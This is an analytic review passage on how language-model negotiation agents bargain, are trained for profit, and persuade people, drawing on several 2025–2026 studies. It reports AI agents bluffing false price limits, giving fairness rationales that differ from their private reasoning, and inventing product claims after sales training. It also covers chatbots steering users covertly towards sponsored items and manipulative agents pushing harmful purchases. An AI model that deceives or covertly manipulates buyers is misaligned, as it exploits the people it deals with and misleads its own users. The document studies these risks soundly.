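A much larger experiment found almost no advantage in moving first. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A seller that made a product for $30 a unit bargained with a shop that would resell it for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the shop knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). In the main experiment, with each model playing both sides, the shop got 54.1% of the surplus when it opened and 52.8% when the seller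 did. The corrected estimates of this advantage for human negotiators are also near zero.

The first payment proposed and the final payment were more strongly correlated when the shop opened (0.86) than when the seller did (0.38), but this reflected the shop's needs more than any anchoring advantage from opening. A shop that expects high demand asks for about 80 units straight away and ends up paying for about that many. A seller that doesn't know the demand proposes about 60, which suits neither kind of shop. Among high-demand shops alone, the correlation was 0.69 when the shop opened and 0.73 when the seller did. Among low-demand shops, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.48.

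### Buyers that think for longer

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. People are less influenced by an anchor when they list objections to it, so a model that reasons first might be less influenced too. Takenami and colleagues tested this by replacing the buyer with a reasoning model and keeping the seller the same.

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, was less affected by the seller's high opening offer. The offer reduced its utility by 0.26, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5. With a warning, QwQ lost nothing on average, while Qwen2.5 still lost 0.20.

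OpenAI's o1 resisted the tactic better than GPT-4o only when warned, losing 0.20 compared with GPT-4o's 0.32. Without a warning, o1 lost 0.40, slightly more than GPT-4o's 0.38. However, o1 started from a higher baseline and paid less than GPT-4o in all three conditions. In one negotiation over the apartment, where both buyers knew about the tactic and the opening price was $2,850, GPT-4o agreed to $2,400 and o1 held out for $1,950.

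So extra reasoning doesn't reliably protect a buyer that hasn't been told what to look for. The warning combined information with coaching, and the coaching may account for most of the warning's effect. Its first piece of advice was to concentrate on one's own target, which is one of the remedies that removed the first-offer advantage among human negotiators in Galinsky and Mussweiler's research.

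The researchers also gave each agent a random personality, such as "a bit nervous" or "very bold", and found no significant link between a buyer's personality and how much more it paid when the seller opened high. This may be weak evidence about the effect of character, because a personality assigned by prompt need not correspond to a stable disposition, as Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) point out in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*.

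### Paying more and reporting satisfaction

After each negotiation, both agents answered a 16-question survey designed for human negotiators, using a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o buyers who faced a high opening paid more, yet gave slightly higher ratings to both the process (5.42 versus 5.30) and the outcome (5.00 versus 4.96). Llama 3 buyers also gave slightly higher ratings, while those of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 hardly changed. Takenami and colleagues looked more closely at 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations and found that in 32 of them the buyer was more satisfied after the high opening.

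They suggest that the buyer treats the seller's concessions as its own success. This resembles Thaler's transaction utility, but the people in Petrowsky and colleagues' review were less satisfied after an ambitious opening offer.

A model's survey answers are also a poor measure of anything like a feeling. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate the same conversations again, the buyer's average rating of the baseline process rose from 5.30 to 5.96, a far bigger change than the one they were studying. The small gap in favour of high openings appeared again in the second ratings, so it is probably a real pattern in what GPT-4o writes. A buying agent could therefore give its user a slightly more cheerful report of the haggling after a worse deal.

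### The buyer's budget as an anchor

A buyer can also reveal a number that leads it to overpay. Zhu and colleagues instructed the buyers in their simulations not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, even when it was above the listed retail price, and some buyers accepted without objection. Most of the weaker models overpaid in this way at least occasionally when their budget was 20% above retail, but GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models did not.

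This is fairly pure exploitation. A buyer's budget of $600 is not evidence of what a camera with a $500 price tag is worth, and the seller profits only because the buyer's agent treats the budget as a reasonable price. The sellers adopted this tactic when instructed to maximise profit, though no prompt described it.

Budgets affected buyers even below that level. All were told to get the lowest possible price, but those with generous budgets tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points depending on the budget. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money can only accept a low price.

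To estimate how much money a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers using GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer. Weak sellers facing DeepSeek-R1 took in 7% to 14% less. The buyers' loss looks small partly because DeepSeek-R1 conceded so little as a seller that even the strongest buyer got only 6.1% off. GPT-3.5 got 3.0% off, about half that. Houses also count for much more than phones or laptops in the dollar averages. The buyer always made the first offer, so these figures don't measure the effect of a high opening offer from the seller.

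### Models that give too much away

In other experiments, models were too generous to exploit anyone. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing a total of nine swaps and could not send messages.

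The statistical program was a Bayesian agent that assigned probabilities to how much the other players might value their chips and revised those probabilities after every acceptance or refusal. It proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. Other players often refused, but groups of these agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain.

In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% and groups of people 59%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which is equal in number even if the two players value the chips very differently. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed some swaps that would have left them worse off. Other models accepted most of these offers. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind, so the experiment doesn't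 show how a generous model would fare against a person or a Bayesian agent.

Takenami's GPT-4o sellers bargained hard, whereas GPT-4o gave chips away in this game. The obvious difference is that the chip traders had no seller role, no target price and no instruction to open high. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may make models avoid friction by default. If so, one line in a prompt can evidently override that default.

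Only some newer models share the habit. When Liang and Xu matched the three companies' best models against one another, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, and it tended to respond with a modest mark-up on its costs. GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Gemini 3 Pro 48%. Gemini 3 Pro was also the strongest buyer, and its first offers would have given it 82% to 92% of the surplus, although its prompt never mentioned anchoring.

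Even these models did not use all their bargaining power, and they settled closer to an even split than theory predicts, as people often do. Liang and Xu told both sides how quickly each one's profit would shrink with every round of delay. When the shop would lose 60% per round and the seller only 10%, the shop's share of the surplus should in theory be about 13%, but it averaged 40% across the nine models. With the positions roughly reversed, the shop should get 91%, but it got 71%.

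### Counting appeals to fairness

A model can appeal to fairness in public while reasoning in purely self-interested terms in private. In Liang and Xu's experiment, each agent wrote a message to the other side and a private note of its reasoning, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the two and flagged turns with this mismatch. On average, it flagged 39% of turns by OpenAI sellers, 51% by Qwen sellers and 73% by Google sellers. For buyers, the figures were 39% for OpenAI, 59% for Qwen and 63% for Google. Sellers claimed constraints that didn't exist less often, in 6% to 9% of their turns.

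Liang and Xu describe these labels as exploratory because no human coders checked them. The prompts also made a mismatch more likely, since they included instructions to write a message to the other side and to put "true strategic thinking" in the private note. The mismatch is not necessarily deceptive. If $45 a unit is halfway between the seller's cost and the shop's resale price, the seller can reasonably call it fair even if its only motive is to close the deal.

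A repeat of the experiment allowed only numerical offers, to test whether talking affected the sellers' share of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini's sellers kept 60% when they could talk and 36% when they couldn't, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 58% to 49%. GPT-5.2's share showed no detectable change, and Gemini 3 Flash's sellers kept slightly more without talking, 54% compared with 49%. Talking helped some sellers, but these totals don't show whether appeals to fairness were the reason.

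The experiment could not test whether sellers would invent a rise in costs, the simplest kind of fairness framing, because both sides knew that a unit cost $30 to make. One seller did make a false claim about costs when it offered 45 units for $900 and said the price "respects your budget while also ensuring I cover my costs". The units would cost $1,350 to make, so the seller would have lost $450, apparently through bad arithmetic. A measure of dishonesty based on false claims would have to separate lies from mistakes like this one.

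### Ability and inclination

Takenami's result is good evidence that an owner can get a language model to use anchoring simply by asking. Four models from three companies, none trained specifically to bargain, raised prices substantially after reading a few lines about the tactic. The instruction to open high was the same for every item, so the extra amount gave the buyer no information about the goods. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be harder to influence as buyers, but they can probably still open high as sellers.

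There is less evidence on what models are inclined to do, and it varies from model to model. In the printed baseline conversation, GPT-4o opened at exactly its target price. Gemini 3 Pro made extreme first offers without being told to, and Zhu's sellers took advantage of budgets that buyers accidentally revealed. But these agents had been prompted to "get a higher deal price" or maximise profit, which already encourages hard bargaining. The same models might have bargained less aggressively with different wording.

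A better test of a model's inclinations would give the seller an ordinary goal and some private facts, such as what it paid for the camera and what earlier buyers paid, and then check its messages against those facts. Zhu and colleagues came close by giving only the seller the wholesale cost, but they counted broken limits and overpayments instead of false claims. The test would need many differently worded prompts, including some that ask for honesty. Its results would apply only to the model as tested, which may sell differently if its owner later trains it for profit.

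## Does training for profit teach an agent these tactics?

If prompting doesn't make a model bargain hard enough, its owner can train it by having it negotiate thousands of times and reinforcing whatever earned the most. Several research teams did this in 2026. Training made models open more ambitiously and hold out longer. Some trained agents bluffed, but untrained ones do too. Trained sellers also learned to identify which buyer would pay the most. None of these experiments tested whether they learned the separate skill of identifying which buyer is easily anchored or moved by an appeal to fairness.

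### A buyer paid by its share of the surplus

The most detailed account of such training concerns a buyer, not a seller. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It haggled over products from Amazon with an untrained copy of itself, which played the seller. If they agreed on a price *P*, the buyer's reward was

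*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. With a budget of $500 and a cost of $300, buying the camera for $320 scores 0.9, $400 scores 0.5 and $500 scores 0. Failing to agree also scores 0. For some products the budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal had a negative score and the buyer did best to walk away. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1. The rewards are "verifiable" because a program can calculate them from the transcript, without anyone judging how well the buyer argued.

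Before each update to the model, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. Training then reinforced everything the buyer had written in the better-scoring attempts. If one of those attempts contained a low offer, a good argument and a false statement, training reinforced all three.

Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget. During the first 12 updates, its opening offers fell steeply because lower offers led to better prices. Between updates 12 and 20, its opening offers were so low that sellers kept refusing. Conversations grew longer, and the buyer closed fewer deals than at any other stage. From update 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly, and the number of deals recovered. Its opening offers then fell again until training stopped at update 60, but this time it still closed about 90% of possible deals.

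Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to persuasion, since the buyer was making aggressive offers without driving sellers away. They may be right, but they report no version in which the buyer could send only numbers, so better-timed concessions could also explain this phase.

The trained buyer's average reward was 0.77 on 128 products it hadn't seen in training. The untrained model scored 0.01, and the best of the other models, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, scored 0.40. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both closed about 92% of their deals, so nearly all of the difference came from the price. Part of the lead probably came from practice against this seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41 and it closed 75% of its deals. GPT-5.4 as a buyer scored 0.18 against that seller and closed 91%.

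The researchers also told the seller to beg, to see whether buyers would take pity on it. The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and GPT-5.4's from 0.40 to 0.38, so the trained buyer did better with or without the begging. Liu and colleagues warn of "artificial empathy" in general-purpose models, but begging barely lowered GPT-5.4's reward.

### Ten dollars for a bottle of cologne

One of the test products was a men's cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, the seller demanded $60, and the buyer then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer got none of the surplus.

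The trained buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, calling it fair, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted, for a reward of 0.79.

The buyer could have gone $26 higher. In its private notes for that turn, it had called $35 viable and $30 a "strong pressure point". Its $10 opening offer was less than half the seller's cost, so the offer didn't indicate what the cologne was worth.

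But the seller had bluffed as well. It said it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was almost $7 lower. Nobody had trained it to bargain, so models evidently don't need a profit reward to bluff.

The trained buyer's opening line also closely follows an example in its prompt. To show the required format, the researchers had included a sample reply in which a buyer offers $10 for an apple listed at $15 and says, "I'm tight on budget." The trained buyer used almost the same sentence and also offered $10, but for a product listed at $70. The untrained buyer had read the same sample and offered $50. So training seems to have taught the model that a borrowed line works, without requiring it to invent one. A company's sales scripts could also supply lines to borrow, and training would favor those that raise prices, whether or not they were true of the item for sale.

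### Turning the reward round

A seller's share of the surplus is (*P* − *C*) / (*B* − *C*), which is 1 minus the buyer's share. Training a seller the same way should therefore favour high opening prices and claims that it can go no lower, at least against opponents that give way as readily. But a seller has more to misrepresent than a buyer, because it often knows what earlier customers paid and what the good cost, while a buyer can mostly bluff about its own budget, patience and other options.

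Experiments with trained sellers can now test some of this. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3 model to sell one item to any of three buyers. It talked to each buyer separately and could send only seven messages in total. The buyers were copies of the trained buyer from the earlier experiment. The seller's reward was its profit as a share of the gap between its cost and the public list price, capped at 1. The seller scored 0 if it sold nothing and −1 if it offered to sell below cost.

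Over the first 12 updates, this seller learned not to sell at a loss. It then closed more deals at prices close to cost until about update 30, when it began to hold out for more. It never went through a phase of extreme demands and deadlock. Its share of the gap on completed sales rose from under 15% to 68% by update 72. On new products, it took 70% of the gap and made a sale 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1 with high reasoning took 18% and made a sale 68% of the time.

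In one test, the models were selling a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The trained seller told the buyer with the largest budget, "I cannot accept less than list price." That buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and later to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The untrained model sold the caddy for $19. If the false limit caused part of the rise in the buyer's offers, the seller exploited the buyer in the sense used here, whether or not such bluffing is permissible.

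It is unclear how much training added to the bluffing, because the experiment's main measures cover prices, completed sales and the choice of buyer, not whether the seller's statements were true. A transcript from a later experiment shows the same kind of reward favouring an honest statement. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller with three similar products and three buyers, each of whom could buy only one. The seller turned down $40 for a video recorder because the offer was "below my cost", which was true, as the recorder had cost $42.07. The reward depends only on the final prices and on following the rules, so it does not distinguish this statement from the false one about the caddy.

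The sellers' opening prices were also fairly ordinary, at or a little below the list price, which every buyer could already see. Because the reward stopped rising at the list price, they had nothing to gain by asking for more. Training taught them to start near the top of the allowed range and stay there as long as that was profitable. They did not learn to invent a "usual price", and the set-up gave them no reason to.

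The seller in *Learning to Sell* gave up some sales for a better margin. It sold 65% of its items and captured 42.5% of the profit available at list prices, while GPT-5.4 sold 78% and captured 31.5%. Some of the additional unsold items presumably had buyers who would have paid more than the seller's cost, so this strategy can reduce the total surplus as well as shift it from buyers to the seller.

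In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found a clearer change in how trained sellers open negotiations. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and a service plan. The reward was the value of the contract to the seller. GPT-5.5 and a smaller GPT model played the buyers in training, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra played them in the tests.

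Sellers were prompted to start conversationally. The untrained 31-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations. After training, it did so in 75%, and in 99.7% when each training step changed the model more. That last version's first proposals were ambitious, worth 0.76 on a scale from 0 (the seller's worst possible contract) to 1 (its best). Its final contracts were worth about 0.62.

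Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether these openings caused the better results. One of their smaller models improved the most but named terms at the start in only 21% of negotiations. To find out, they would have to hold the opening fixed and vary the rest.

They also measured how much of the sellers' gains came out of the buyer's share. A contract with many terms can make both sides better off if each gives way on what it cares about less. With the standard step size, the two largest sellers took 88% and 93% of their gains from the buyer's share. With larger steps, the figures fell to 55% and 48% because the contracts were worth more in total. The same profit reward can therefore produce a seller that mostly takes from the buyer or one that also finds better trades, depending on the step size.

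### Finding the buyer who will pay

The trained seller of the caddy made 99.5% of its sales to the richest of its three buyers, compared with 35% to 57% for untrained models. One buyer could pay about half of the list price, another about three quarters, and the third slightly more than the full price. All three opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller couldn't tell from their first offers who could pay the most. In the transcript, it asked each buyer for the list price and then concentrated on the one whose offers rose.

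Finding the buyer with the highest limit resembles personalised pricing, except that the seller gets its data from the conversation. The buyer of the caddy had a budget of $38.37 and paid $32.50. It might have got a better price, but it still gained from the deal.

The skill was also less impressive in a looser test by Liu and colleagues, where five buyers chose their own opening offers and had budgets anywhere from 40% to 115% of the list price. The trained seller made 71% of its sales to the richest buyer, compared with 69% for GPT-5.1 without extra reasoning, which usually talked to only one buyer. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, so simply selling to whoever opened highest would have done nearly as well.

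To exploit an individual buyer's bias, a seller would have to notice something besides the buyer's budget, such as that one buyer clings to the first number mentioned or that another always agrees to split the difference. The caddy seller had little chance to learn this because its training buyers were copies of a single model with different budgets. The simulation also rejected any bid above a buyer's budget, so the seller could not persuade a buyer to exceed it. Real customers have no such safeguard, so if a seller trained on them found an argument that made them willing to pay more, the reward would reinforce it just as it reinforces finding out what they were already willing to pay.

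One of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers may have learned the weaknesses of a particular kind of opponent. They trained this seller, a version of their smallest model, with steps ten times the standard size and only against GPT buyers. In tests, it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, compared with a difference of 0.03 to 0.08 for other versions of the same model. It also negotiated strangely, leaking fragments of computer code into the buyer-visible text of 92% of its messages. The tests used only one buyer from each company, which isn't enough to show that the seller had found a weakness of GPT models in general. Even if it had, it would have learned a flaw shared by a family of models rather than detected a bias in one customer.

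A more direct test would be to give simulated buyers the same budget but different known biases, and check whether the trained seller uses different tactics on each.

### Sales pitches that drift from the truth

Training on sales can also affect how truthfully a model describes the goods. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different biographies, who chose between two pitches for each product. The models were then trained to imitate the winning pitches. In a variant called text feedback, they also learned to predict the customers' comments.

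The best-known result, a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two versions of Llama. The version trained only to imitate winners was chosen over untrained Llama 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split, and its rate of misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. The version also trained with text feedback was chosen 55.9% of the time, and its rate rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in a test of 1,024.

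El and Zou gave GPT-4o each pitch with the product's description and asked whether the pitch directly or indirectly recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in trade. They ran this check three times and averaged the results. In two runs, untrained Llama and the text-feedback version had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole 14.0% rise in the average rate comes from the other run.

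El and Zou also compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements of 20 pitches, and the two matched on 18. The agreement is good, but 20 pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be enough to produce most of the flagged pitches.

A second set of simulated customers, described only by facts such as age and income, provides somewhat better evidence. With these customers, text feedback raised Llama's rate of misleading pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run of the check on the trained model gave a higher rate than any run on the untrained one. The increase is only about 12 pitches in 1,024. Qwen's results fit the idea of a tradeoff between sales and honesty less well. With the original customers, its rate of misleading pitches started below 1% and rose by a relative 40% to 57%, while its sales hardly improved. Training for sales probably makes false claims slightly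 more common, but the experiment doesn't show that the false claims caused the extra sales.

Every prompt told the models to stay "true to the provided description". After training with text feedback, one pitch still referred to the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. The instruction may have prevented many other false claims, but El and Zou did not run a comparison without it.

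In a test with 38 people, who made 925 choices, participants preferred pitches from the text-feedback version of Llama to the original model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. Participants didn't spend any money, and the result doesn't show whether they liked the misleading pitches in particular. But it is evidence that training a model with simulated customers can make it more persuasive to real people.

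The silicone claim misrepresents the product rather than the price, but the same process could reinforce an invented former price, since a customer reading the pitch can't check either. El and Zou also found that OpenAI's training service rejected a job on election speeches but accepted one on sales pitches.

### What the reward leaves out

A real seller's profit depends on more than the price of one sale, and its owner has to decide how much of the rest to include in the reward. One such decision is how much to penalise the seller when the buyer walks out, and a small change in that penalty can reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose that holding out gives the seller a 60% chance of taking 80% of the surplus, and a gentler approach gives it a 90% chance of taking 50%. If failure scores 0, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, holding out averages 0.48 and the gentler approach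 0.45. If failure scores −0.3, as it did for Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, holding out averages 0.36 and the gentler approach 0.42.

Training on human buyers' responses should lead an AI seller to use gentler tactics. Petrowsky and colleagues found that extreme opening offers made people angry and more likely to break off talks. A seller trained only on simulated buyers that don't react this way may learn to open too high for people, and its owner would then lose sales until the seller learned to open lower.

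Repeat business gives the owner another reason for restraint. Suppose hard bargaining earns $120 on a camera and 40% of customers come back, while softer bargaining earns $90 and 50% come back. If a returning customer brings in $200 of later profit, hard bargaining is worth $200 in total and softer bargaining $190. If a returning customer brings in $400, the totals are $280 and $290. A reward that counts only the first sale favours hard bargaining in both cases. The owner of a shop with loyal customers would therefore want to include later purchases in the reward, though the data might take months to arrive.

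Reputation works in a similar way, but Liu and colleagues' simulations removed it by keeping every conversation private. A buyer who heard that the caddy's price couldn't go below $34.99 never learned that someone else got it for $32.50. Human customers can compare prices with friends or post screenshots.

An owner could also penalise false statements directly. The caddy seller's training suggests that a firm penalty can work quickly when a program can check the rule. At the start, the seller offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of negotiations, and after 12 updates it did so in about one in 200. The same program had access to the seller's cost, so it could have subtracted points whenever the seller claimed a false minimum price. The penalty would be harder to apply to statements that only imply something false, such as "I'd struggle to go lower", which might affect the buyer in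 the same way as the bluff and still pass the check.

Adding later purchases to the reward would discourage tactics that customers resent, including ones that no program can recognise. But it would do little to discourage tactics that leave buyers pleased with the deal even though they paid too much.

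## Do people notice when an AI gets the better of them?

In experiments with persuasive AIs, most people notice little of the AI's influence. But those people were usually choosing between products or letting an agent trade for them, and there is much less evidence on people who haggle over a price with an AI themselves.

### Steering people towards a free book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which retrieved five books at a time from the catalogue.

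For one group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For a second, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third group got the same persuasion, but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. For a fourth, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

The researchers then asked whether people had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering.

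| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give 20%, so the order of the books made little difference, while the instruction to persuade had a large effect. The five models were about equally persuasive.

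Detection scores were low mainly because people didn't suspect anything. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any steering, but 80.1% of the books they named were correct. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion cut the detection score by about half. It also reduced the chatbot's influence from 39 percentage points above the search page to 18, so people may have missed the steering partly because there was less of it.

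The chatbots praised sponsored books so consistently that the effect of praise can't be estimated from the data. The best predictor of whether a reader chose a sponsored book was how the chatbot described the other books. Warnings and caveats about the other books were associated with a 20.9-point higher chance of choosing a sponsored one, flat, perfunctory descriptions of them with an 18.9-point higher chance, and pitches tailored to the reader with an 11.8-point higher chance. These are only associations, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. Outright fabrication was rare, so checking the chatbot's facts would seldom have exposed the steering. The sponsored books were selected at random, so the difference in tone was no guide to which book was better.

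To see whether people valued what they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers concluded that the persuasion had genuinely convinced people.

That is a generous reading. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and about two thirds of participants gave theirs up for $1, so most can't have cared much which one they had. The offer also tested whether they valued the book at more than $1, but the likely harm was missing a book they would have liked more. That loss was probably small, because the chatbot was choosing among close matches to the reader's request. A shop would promote its most profitable goods instead of a random selection, so its customers could lose more.

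Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose between the book and the dollar again. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about 35%, compared with a fall of 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly one in seven of the chatbot users who had kept their book therefore changed their minds.

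### What a label does

Online shops already label paid promotions, so the group that saw labels is especially relevant to policy. The warning and labels together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, not a statistically significant change. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, and the researchers recruited this group in February 2026, a few weeks after the group without labels. But even a 12-point fall would leave the chatbot more than twice as effective as the search page.

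Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the sponsorship label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the chatbots' arguments. In some messages, the chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot worked advertising into its answers. Even with a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than ordinary answers, but when the ads were disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that has to disclose its ads therefore has a commercial reason to make the disclosure easy to miss.

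Telling buyers that the seller is a machine once had a much larger effect. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals. Chatbots that didn't say they were machines sold as well as proficient human workers, but disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

Shoppers may have become less wary since then. Tannenbaum tested Javo, a sales agent from the company he works for, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, and revenue per visitor was still 10% higher than without an agent. The comparison with 2019 is loose, because renewing a loan is unlike shopping online and visitors could ignore Javo's chat window. Javo always disclosed that it was an AI, so the trial can't show how much the disclosure reduced sales.

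### Bad advice that seemed helpful

People had little to lose in the book experiment. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an AI steer people towards options that were bad for them, though only in imaginary situations. The 233 participants discussed either purchases or personal problems with it. Each purchase scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that exceeded the buyer's needs.

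The paper compared three agents: a neutral one that tried to help, a manipulative one with a hidden aim, and a version of the manipulative agent that also had a list of established psychological tactics. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the manipulative agent, and 59.6% with the version that had the list. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent, which is still far below the other two.

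In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of people still called the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The researchers never asked about hidden motives, but 13.2% of those who met the manipulative agent mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9% of those who met the version with the list of tactics. Each group had about 39 people, so the difference is roughly 5 people against 11 and could be chance. If it is real, the list made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. The list didn't lead people to switch to harmful options more often, but it did shift their ratings of the options further.

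*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) added a small financial stake. The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. The model argued for one of the funds, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one. People who had talked to the model were more likely than the comparison group to change which fund they favoured and to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their chosen investments. They believed the investments could double or halve the bonus.

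Explicitly telling the model to use manipulative tactics didn't significantly increase either effect, though it did make more people firmer in a view they already held. In a parallel task on public policy, the researchers looked for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The instruction raised the share of the model's replies with at least one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make the model significantly more persuasive. An AI seller that uses fewer recognisable tricks may therefore be just as effective, and it gives people less to notice.

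### Worse prices, the same fairness ratings

Anthropic's Project Deal tested whether people notice when their agent gets a worse price. In two of the project's four markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The employees didn't know about the random assignment when they answered a survey about the deals.

Anthropic reports several price gaps, which are easy to confuse because each comes from a different comparison:

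| Price gap | What it compares |
|---|---|
| $3.64 more with Opus selling | The 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other |
| $2.68 more with Opus selling, $2.45 less with Opus buying | Estimates from all 782 deals, adjusted for the item and for the model on the other side |
| $24.18 against $18.63 | Average prices when Opus sold to Haiku and when Opus sold to Opus, for different sets of items |

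The $5.55 difference between the averages in the last row is the largest but the least informative, because Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things. The best estimate is that a weaker agent cost a buyer $2.45 per item, in a market where the median price was $12.

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, with a margin of error of about half a point. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

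Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The findings fit that conclusion, but 28 people are too few to establish it. Even if 70% of people preferred the results they got with Opus, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. People's results also differed in what they bought and sold, and getting a snowboard they wanted could easily matter more to them than a few dollars. No one lost money through Haiku, because Anthropic honoured only the deals from a market in which every agent was Opus.

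The equal fairness ratings needn't be a mistake either, because the broken bike's two prices, $65 and $38, may both lie between the least its owner would accept and the most its buyer would pay. People notice a bad deal more easily when they have a figure to compare it with. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated case in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the buyer's agent agreed to $900. Anyone would notice paying $400 more than they had planned, but few people would notice an extra $2.45 on a second-hand toy.

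### Haggling with a machine

In the studies so far, nobody bargained with an AI over a price they would actually have to pay. In *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), visitors to a public event tried to buy an imaginary used car from an early version of ChatGPT. The visitors knew the car was worth between $10,000 and $50,000, and the chatbot's opening price was $45,000.

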